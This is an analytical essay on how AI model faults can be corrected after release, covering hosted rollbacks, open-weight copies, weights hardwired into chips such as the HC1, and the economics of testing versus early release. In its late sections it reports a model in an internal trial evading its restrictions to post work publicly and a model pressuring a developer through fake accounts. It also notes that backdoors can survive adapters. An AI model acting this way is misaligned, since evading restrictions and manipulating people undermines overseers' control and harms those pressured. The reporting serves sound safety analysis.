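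Products built on a model can depend on its version too. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes advice from Anthropic to customers, which warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and suggests removing some of them. If a company followed this advice in early June, its shortened instructions would have had to work with an older model, Opus 4.8, from June 12. Unless the company had saved the long instructions, its product could have become worse even though Opus 4.8 had not changed.

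A developer can avoid some of these problems by sending only certain requests to an older model. When Fable 5.2's filters block a question about cybersecurity, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology questions. Users keep the new model for everything else. The filters are also separate from the weights, so Anthropic can adjust them without changing the model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. But this approach needs a filter that recognises the risky requests, so it is less suited to a fault such as flattery, which can appear in any conversation.

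### Copies the developer cannot reach

All of these corrections depended on the developer running the model. A developer cannot roll back copies of a model that others have downloaded. As a commentator told the Marketing AI Institute after the GPT-4o episode, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." A company that downloaded the weights can roll back its own copy if it kept the earlier file, but nobody can force an update on it or switch the model off, so an order like the one of 12 June would not have interrupted its service.

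The same independence means a faulty copy can stay in use indefinitely. Faulty chips can also stay in use after they are sold, but Intel knew which motherboard makers had bought the faulty Cougar Point chipsets. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, and those people can pass on further copies.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that gives the wrong time for a ferry, and a travel company fine-tunes its copy on 5,000 booking conversations. A month later the developer publishes a corrected checkpoint. The travel company can download it in an hour, but the new checkpoint lacks the company's fine-tuning, so the company has to repeat that work, test the result and check that its booking software still works. If few of its customers take that ferry, it may reasonably decide to keep the old model.

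Removing a model altogether is harder still. A company would have to find every product that contains the model, then choose, adapt and test a replacement for each. This could take a large organisation far longer than the day OpenAI needed to roll back GPT-4o.

The law offers only limited help. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the US government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A developer that wants to be able to correct every copy has to decide that before publishing the weights.

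## AI models wired into a chip's metal layers

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can replace the file with a corrected one, unless the weights are part of a chip's wiring. In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, introduced such a chip, the HC1. It runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and changing the weights requires a metal-layer respin.

### The HC1 and its new owner

Most AI processors keep a model's weights in separate memory chips and fetch them again for every token, which uses a lot of time and power. The HC1 computes where the weights are stored. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* describes two kinds of memory on the chip. The weights are in read-only memory, which the factory sets through the wiring, while rewritable memory holds any adapters and data from the current conversation.

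Taalas says the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Bajic, who runs Taalas, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this is nearly ten times the speed of the best existing systems, at a tenth of the power. The company made the HC1 measurements itself. The chip stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on an ordinary processor.

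Taalas first offered the chip through a chatbot demonstration and an online service. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) calls it a test chip. Faults in customer-owned cards are therefore still mostly hypothetical. Taalas also designed a successor, the HC2, for models of about 20 billion weights, and expects to spread bigger models over many chips.

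AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own AI processors. The purchase closed on 17 November, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026). The price was about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions Taalas still has to meet.

### How a wire can hold a weight

Taalas keeps its method secret. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe another method in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They have simulated their design but not built it. It would hold OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, on 16 chips.

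Each weight in this design has four bits, so it can take only 16 values. Every computing unit has 16 regions, one for each value, and a wire carries each input to the region that matches its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by its value once, because *ax*₁ + *ax*₂ = *a*(*x*₁ + *x*₂).

Suppose a unit has inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4, with weights 2, −1, 2 and −1. The first and third inputs go to the region for 2, and the others go to the region for −1. The result is 2 × (3 + 2) − 1 × (5 + 4) = 1. An engineer changes the second weight from −1 to 2 by moving one wire, and the result becomes 2 × (3 + 5 + 2) − 1 × 4 = 16.

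The heater chip could be repaired only if it had a suitable spare gate nearby. This design cannot run out of spares, because any input can go to any region. A respin can therefore replace all the weights, as long as the model keeps the same structure.

A focused ion beam could in principle move one of these wires, but correcting a model usually requires moving too many of them. A ROME edit alters a whole matrix, which typically has about 17 million weights. The beam would need more than six months to change them all at one second per weight.

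### Two metal layers and two months

According to SiliconANGLE, only two of the HC1's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. Taalas told The Next Platform that it can turn a new set of weights into working cards in two months.

A full factory run for a 7-nanometre chip takes 80 to 85 days, and the HC1 uses a closely related 6-nanometre process. Two months is therefore plausible only if the factory keeps a stock of wafers already processed up to the layers that change. SiliconANGLE, however, says the two months refers to tape-out, in which case manufacturing might take additional time.

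Taalas also says that training a model costs about 100 times as much as putting it into custom chips in reasonable volumes. At that ratio, the chips for a model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $3 million. The ratio cannot hold for small models. The 6.9-billion-weight models in the filtering experiments cost roughly $48,000 each to train, and 1% of that is $480, which is less than the price of a single mask.

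If a mask set for this process costs $10 million and contains 60 masks of equal price, two masks cost about $330,000. But a large model needs many chips, and each holds different weights. At 20 billion weights per chip, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek R1 would fill 34 chips. Replacing all the weights would then take 68 masks and cost about $11 million.

The cost depends on how the developer corrects the model. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so all 34 chips would need new masks. A ROME edit changes only one layer, and Taalas plans to divide large models so that each chip handles certain layers. The developer might then have to revise only the two masks for one chip. The choice between editing and fine-tuning would then make a difference of millions of dollars, which is rare.

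Liu and colleagues estimate a higher cost for their own design, which puts the weights in four metal layers and the vias between them. New weights for all 16 chips would cost $44.3 million, including $36.9 million for masks. The first version would cost $184 million.

### One wrong ferry time, four fixes

Suppose a ferry company has installed 1,000 cards like the HC1 in information kiosks on its piers. The model in the wiring gives 22:00 for the last island ferry, and the correct time is 21:00. The company has four ways to correct the answer:

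| Fix | Likely time | Kiosks already installed |
|---|---|---|
| Add the correct time to the model's instructions | minutes | corrected once they receive the new instructions |
| Load an adapter | hours or days, mostly for testing | corrected once they receive the adapter |
| Make new cards from two revised masks | about two months | not corrected |
| Replace the installed cards | two months, plus the visits to each pier | corrected one at a time |

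The first fix is clearly the best for correcting a single ferry time. Instructions are less suitable for a fault such as flattery, which may need an adapter.

An adapter can also carry some weight edits, because a ROME edit has the same form as a rank-1 adapter. The company could calculate the edit as usual and load it into the rewritable memory without making new masks. Bajic says the HC1 supports LoRA adapters but does not say how large they can be or which layers they can change. A rank-8 adapter for every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 42 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, in the same memory that holds the conversation.

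Before ordering new masks, the company can run the corrected weights on an ordinary processor and compare the answers, so it does not need an edited chip as a preview, unlike the heater's engineers. But it has to test the weights in the form the chip will store. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values. If these are 0.01 apart, a correction that moves a weight from 0.020 to 0.023 disappears, because the chip's nearest value is still 0.020. Fine-tuning often makes many small changes like this, so a correction that works on an ordinary processor before the weights are rounded could be lost on the chip.

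Replacing cards is the only fix that removes the old weights from the kiosks. As of February, Taalas had not announced a price for its cards. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025), which proposes a similar chip on an older process, projects $190 per device for a 7-billion-weight model if a factory makes 100,000 of them. Replacing all 100,000 would cost $19 million before labour. At the same price, devices for 1,000 kiosks would cost $190,000, and the new masks could easily cost more than that.

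### What an adapter leaves in the wiring

After the company loads the adapter, the kiosks give 21:00, but the weights that produced 22:00 are still in the chip. The rewritable memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so each kiosk must reload the adapter whenever it starts, as a processor does with a microcode patch. If that step fails without an error message, the kiosk goes back to giving 22:00, by which time the ferry has left.

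This matters more if the fault is dangerous knowledge. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, a tester had to retrain a model to find out whether it still contained information that had apparently been removed. A hardwired model doesn't need such a test, because anyone who controls the card and can start it without the adapter has the original model, including all the information it contained.

An adapter may also miss some versions of the fault, because people chose the examples it was trained on. The wiring still produces the old behaviour wherever the adapter has too little effect, so a backdoor in the original weights could survive, as backdoors have survived ordinary fine-tuning. New masks avoid the problem only if the new weights come from a model without the fault.

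A manufacturer could build cards that run only with an approved adapter. This would prevent the accidental return of 22:00 and make it harder to remove the adapter deliberately, but the card would depend on a working update service for as long as it was in use.

### Protection against tampering

Fixed weights also have a safety advantage. An intruder on an ordinary server can replace the model's file or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Nobody can do this to weights in metal, so an owner who trusts the card's original model can be confident that those weights have not changed.

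The protection does not extend to the rewritable memory. An attacker who can load an adapter can change the model's behaviour the same way the company corrects it. A card that accepted no adapters would be safer from tampering but much harder to fix. A practical compromise would be to accept only adapters digitally signed by the manufacturer, provided the manufacturer keeps the signing key safe.

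Li makes a different security argument, that the weights are harder to copy. A thief would have to take the chip apart layer by layer and photograph it, which Li expects to raise the cost of theft from about $2,000 to more than $50,000. This doesn't protect Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download, alter and run on another processor.

### How soon the model is out of date

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so the model was 19 months old when Taalas introduced the HC1. Bajic concedes that the model is not at the leading edge. The Next Platform argues that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users get attached to particular models, so a fixed model could stay useful for longer. Recent practice at the largest developers suggests a shorter useful life. OpenAI's October and November updates to "chat-latest" were 48 days apart, so a chip based on the October version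 would have been out of date before it arrived.

Li recommends hardwiring only for stable products that need a new model every one or two years, such as medical diagnosis. The energy savings may be worthwhile there, but a hospital could hardly wait two years to correct dangerous advice. A product that rarely needs a new model may still need an urgent correction. Li's paper and the one by Liu and colleagues discuss updates in terms of cost and obsolescence, and neither covers urgent safety corrections to chips already in use.

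Frequent respins might be affordable for a very busy service. Liu and colleagues estimate that their system would cost $186.2 million over three years without updates, compared with $530.4 million for a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors. At $44.3 million per respin, the owner could change the weights seven times in those three years, about once every five months, and still spend less than on the cluster.

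That comparison assumes that a graphics processor produces 45 tokens per second, which looks low for a machine that can serve many users at once. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured a newer processor running a much smaller model, and the processor's total output rose fivefold when the number of users went from one to 16. If the same applied here, a fifth of the cluster would be enough and would cost about $106 million, less than the hardwired system costs before its first respin.

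### Keeping some of the weights changeable

Li also suggests a hybrid chip that would keep the MLPs in the wiring and put the part of the attention component that fine-tuning could adjust in rewritable memory. Li expects this to keep 70–80% of the energy savings. However, the division is awkward for correcting facts, because ROME and MEMIT edit the MLPs.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa's company, Exstill, competes with Taalas and has designed a chip on which a model's structure is permanent but the owner can load new weights. They calculate that it would produce about 20,000 tokens per second for each of 12 users, although nobody has manufactured it yet. The owner could correct the model by loading a new weights file, as on any other processor.

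The main drawback of this flexibility is that it takes more chip area. Exstill's chip would hold 1.7 billion weights on 526 square millimetres, or about 3 million per square millimetre. The HC1 holds nearly 10 million per square millimetre on an older process. Part of the gap is because Exstill's chip also has to store 12 long conversations and the HC1 uses fewer bits per weight.

How much a fault wired into the chip matters also depends on the model's job. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose, among other uses, that a small, fast model draft the next few tokens for a large model, which checks them and rejects those that don't fit its own predictions. If the small model drafted 22:00 and the large model corrected it, the user would still see 21:00, after a slight delay. AMD has not said how it will divide work between Taalas's chips and its own processors, but drafting would suit a model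 that is hard to correct.

A hardwired model would be a poor choice for another proposed use, detecting harmful requests from users. Once people found a wording that got past the model, an adapter might block it within days. If the adapter failed, the wording would keep working until new cards arrived about two months later.

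## Whether cheap correction justifies earlier release

A company that has to wait two months for corrected cards has a strong reason to test an AI model before wiring it into them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can replace it in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so it could release a new version early and correct problems as they appear. But easy correction could make the developer test less carefully, and a rollback does not undo harm the model has already caused.

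### Learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, is a prominent defence of early release. OpenAI once expected AI to jump from toy problems to changing the world, so it treated even weak systems with great caution and initially held back GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, in which developers learn to make the next system safe by studying how people use the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument works only if developers can recover from each system's faults and learn something from them about the next system.

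OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods and that, while staff were trying it out, took unwanted actions the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay is weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet.

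The same trial shows the limits of a quick fix. The model got around its restrictions and posted its work on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a programming contest cited it. The content was harmless, but if it had been a customer's private data, OpenAI would have withdrawn the post too late to keep it private.

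Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 statement subtly pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, not looking for faults would make release easier.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has since defended the approach in stronger terms. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that AI's benefits justify some harm. In November, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026), he said facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Less than two weeks later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for safeguards before each increase in capability. These positions are compatible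 if the safeguards come first and the learning happens between increases.

### Software that vendors can patch

Software companies faced this choice long before AI developers did. Writing a patch costs about the same whether ten customers install it or a million. *Sell First, Fix Later*, an economic model, shows that this gives a company a reason to release a buggier product early and fix it once it has more customers.

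Early release is not necessarily bad for those customers, because they get to use the product sooner. In the 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two companies compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier than a monopolist would and with more bugs, but it invests more in patches.

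A hosted AI model is closer to the software in *Patching the Cloud* (2015), which the vendor runs for its customers. Such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves, but in the paper's economic model it profits most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller proportion of them.

These results depend on the assumption that a patch works, but further training may hide an AI model's fault without fixing it. AI faults can also hurt people who never chose to use the product, such as the software developer whom Mythos 5 pressured through fake accounts.

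### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the case for delay by studying nature conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered irreversible development with uncertain later effects. If people might learn more by waiting, delay has an extra benefit called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

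Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set this out as a choice over two periods. Suppose that clearing a wild valley for farming earns *B* in the first period. In the second it brings a gain *G* with probability *p*, or a loss *L* with probability 1 − *p*, perhaps because the valley turns out to contain a plant with medical uses. Clearing it now is worth

*B* + *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

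Someone who waits until the facts are known, and clears the valley only if that is safe, gets *pG*. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *B*,

that is, when the expected loss it avoids is larger than the income it gives up.

With invented figures of *B* = $10 million, *G* = $50 million, *L* = $60 million and *p* = 70%, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
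| Clear the valley now | $27 million |
| Clear it later without learning anything | $17 million |
| Wait for the facts, then decide | $35 million |

A planner who forgot that new information was coming would compare $27 million with $17 million and start clearing the valley. The quasi-option value is the $18 million difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it. Irreversible actions can still be right under Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. If *B* were $20 million, for example, it would be better to clear the valley immediately.

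The same figures can describe an AI release. Publishing a model's weights is like clearing the valley, because the developer cannot get them back. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, so releasing one is like clearing land that would regrow overnight. The developer earns the $10 million, withdraws the model if it proves harmful and keeps the $35 million from the good outcome, for a total of $45 million. Releasing early therefore beats waiting, but this calculation ignores any harm done before the withdrawal. If a harmful model did more than about $33 million of damage in that time, waiting would be better.

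The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann accepted other economists' reply that the case for some development is stronger if only development can reveal its effects. They thought this was uncommon in conservation, since biologists can study a valley's plants without clearing it. With oil, though, an exploratory well may be the only way to find out what is there.

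Even then, the amount of development needed matters. Suppose clearing 5% of the valley revealed everything. The first period would earn $0.5 million, the good outcome would still be worth $35 million on average, and the expected permanent loss would be $0.9 million. The total of $34.6 million is almost as good as getting the facts for free. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) gives similar advice to companies that buy AI. When the technology is improving quickly, a company may do best to start with a limited pilot and postpone any commitment it can't easily reverse.

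### Adopting a technology that may be hard to give up

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to whole economies. In its model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. One of the paper's examples is schools, which might be unable to stop students using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

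Let *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ be the output of an industry with the old and new technology. In their numerical example, the industry should switch when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would become apparent, and *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The bracketed term is the loss if it could not. This equals the old output lost forever, plus damage of *δ* times the new output, minus the new output itself. The growth rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ and the discount rate *ρ* convert future amounts into present ones.

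If every industry could switch back, *η* would be zero and so would the right side. Each industry should then adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The model therefore justifies delay only if some industries cannot switch back, because an industry that can suffers no damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. They also assume a 50% chance of being stuck with the new technology if it does, and damage of one to five times output. The estimated chance of a disaster falls as years pass without one, reaching about 8% after 20 years. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The condition above implies that no industry should switch for roughly the first 18 years.

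With growth of 3.8%, the first industries should switch after about nine years, but full adoption should take almost 60. A more capable technology does more damage when misused, so the most exposed industries have to be surer that it is safe before they switch.

Private companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they do not bear all of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They also stress that their parameters are very uncertain.

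They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach more. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes learning from early use its central assumption. In its two-period model, harm is more likely to come to light the more people use AI in the first period.

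The table applies his model to invented figures. AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. The last three columns show the best level of adoption in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody learns anything | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
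| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of harm is 35% or 45%, reversible adoption is worthwhile despite an expected loss in the first period, because society can stop if it discovers the harm. This is the strongest formal support here for iterative deployment, and unlike the $45 million calculation, it includes the harm done before the discovery. At 55%, that harm is too likely to justify adopting the technology to learn whether it is harmful.

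Gans thinks laboratory testing suits products such as drugs, which behave in use much as they do in trials. Such testing suits AI less well when the effects depend on how people respond. Laboratory tests might show that a chatbot gives correct answers, but not how a year of using it changes the way students study.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator, and it can go slower than the cap if it sees a danger. They prove that the right cap gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows. But their model assumes the technology can't shrink once it has expanded, so it applies better to published weights than to a chatbot the developer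 can switch off.

### How long to test

For a single product, the choice comes down to how many weeks to spend on testing. Suppose each week costs *c*, including the income lost by releasing later. After *t* weeks, the chance that a serious fault remains is *p*₀e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *p*₀ is the chance before testing and *τ* measures how slowly testing finds faults. If the fault reaches users, it does harm *H* and then costs *F* to fix. The expected total cost is

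*ct* + *p*₀e^(−*t*/*τ*)(*F* + *H*).

The developer should stop when another week of testing costs as much as it saves, which is after

*t* = *τ* ln(*p*₀(*F* + *H*)/(*cτ*))

weeks, or immediately if this is negative. Because *F* and *H* appear only as a sum, a cheap fix makes much difference only if the harm is also small.

The figures below are invented. Testing costs $1 million a week, the initial chance of a fault is 80% and *τ* is four weeks. A fix costs either $20 million, like an expensive respin, or $0.1 million, like a simple change to an AI model.

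| Harm before the fix | Cost of the fix | Best testing time | Chance of a fault at release | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $20 million | 12.7 weeks | 3.3% | $3.3 million |
| $100 million | $0.1 million | 12.0 weeks | 4.0% | $4.0 million |
| $5 million | $20 million | 6.4 weeks | 16% | $0.8 million |
| $5 million | $0.1 million | 0.1 weeks | 78% | $3.9 million |

A fix that is 200 times cheaper justifies releasing only about five days earlier when the harm is $100 million, but the developer should release almost at once when the harm is $5 million.

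The speed of a fix can matter more than its price. Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm a week. A chipmaker that takes ten weeks to replace the faulty chips is in the first row, while an AI developer that finds and removes the fault in half a week is in the last. But harm also accumulates before the developer notices the fault. If that takes 30 weeks, about as long as Anthropic took to find the break-in of January 2026, the harm reaches $300 million and the best testing time is 16.4 weeks, which is longer than the chipmaker's.

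The calculation also assumes that the developer pays for all the harm. If it pays for only 5% of a $100 million harm, it acts as if the harm were $5 million. With a cheap fix, it releases almost immediately and the total expected harm is $78 million. With a $20 million fix, it tests for 6.4 weeks and the total expected harm falls to $16 million. An expensive respin gives a company some reason to be careful even if it ignores the harm to others. An AI developer would need another reason, such as legal liability or a required test.

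### Fixes that fail

A fix may not work the first time. If each attempt fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). At *q* = 50%, the developer needs two attempts on average.

Failed fixes hardly change the best testing time if the AI developer only has to pay for another attempt. Raising the cost of the fix from $0.1 million to $0.2 million lengthens the 12.0 weeks of testing by less than an hour. But if the fault does the same harm again before each new attempt, the best testing time rises by *τ* ln(1/(1 − *q*)), or 2.8 weeks at *q* = 50%. The AI developer should then test for 14.8 weeks, compared with 12.7 for a chipmaker whose respin always works. With $100 million of harm, the AI developer should test for longer than that chipmaker whenever more than about 17% of its fixes fail.

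Attempts are unlikely to be independent. A developer may learn from a failed fix, or may keep failing because it has misunderstood the cause. It may also not know that a fix has failed. The misaligned model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained did well on the standard questions but still sometimes misbehaved on reworded ones. A developer who missed this would stop after one attempt, and the harm would continue.

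### Faults that testing cannot find

The cost of delay could outweigh everything else in the calculation. If a three-month delay costs $1 billion, in line with what Wong and colleagues write about AI chips, each week costs about $77 million. The company should then skip this testing unless a fault would cost more than $385 million. But some of that $1 billion would go to a competitor, so the delay costs society less than it costs the company.

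The formula also assumes that enough testing will find any fault. A further 2% chance of a fault that appears only in real use would raise the expected cost by the same amount however long the developer tests, so the best testing time would not change. OpenAI's argument for learning from use is most convincing for faults like these. It is a reason to add a limited trial after the usual tests, but not to shorten those tests.

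A trial can make early release much safer. If 1% of users received the product first and the harm fell in proportion, a $100 million harm would become $1 million. If the fix is also cheap, the formula gives no testing time before the trial, although the developer would still need to test before releasing the product to everyone else.

Having fewer users does not always reduce the harm proportionally, though. A single user can publish dangerous instructions from a model, and the model in OpenAI's internal trial posted its work publicly before it had any outside users.
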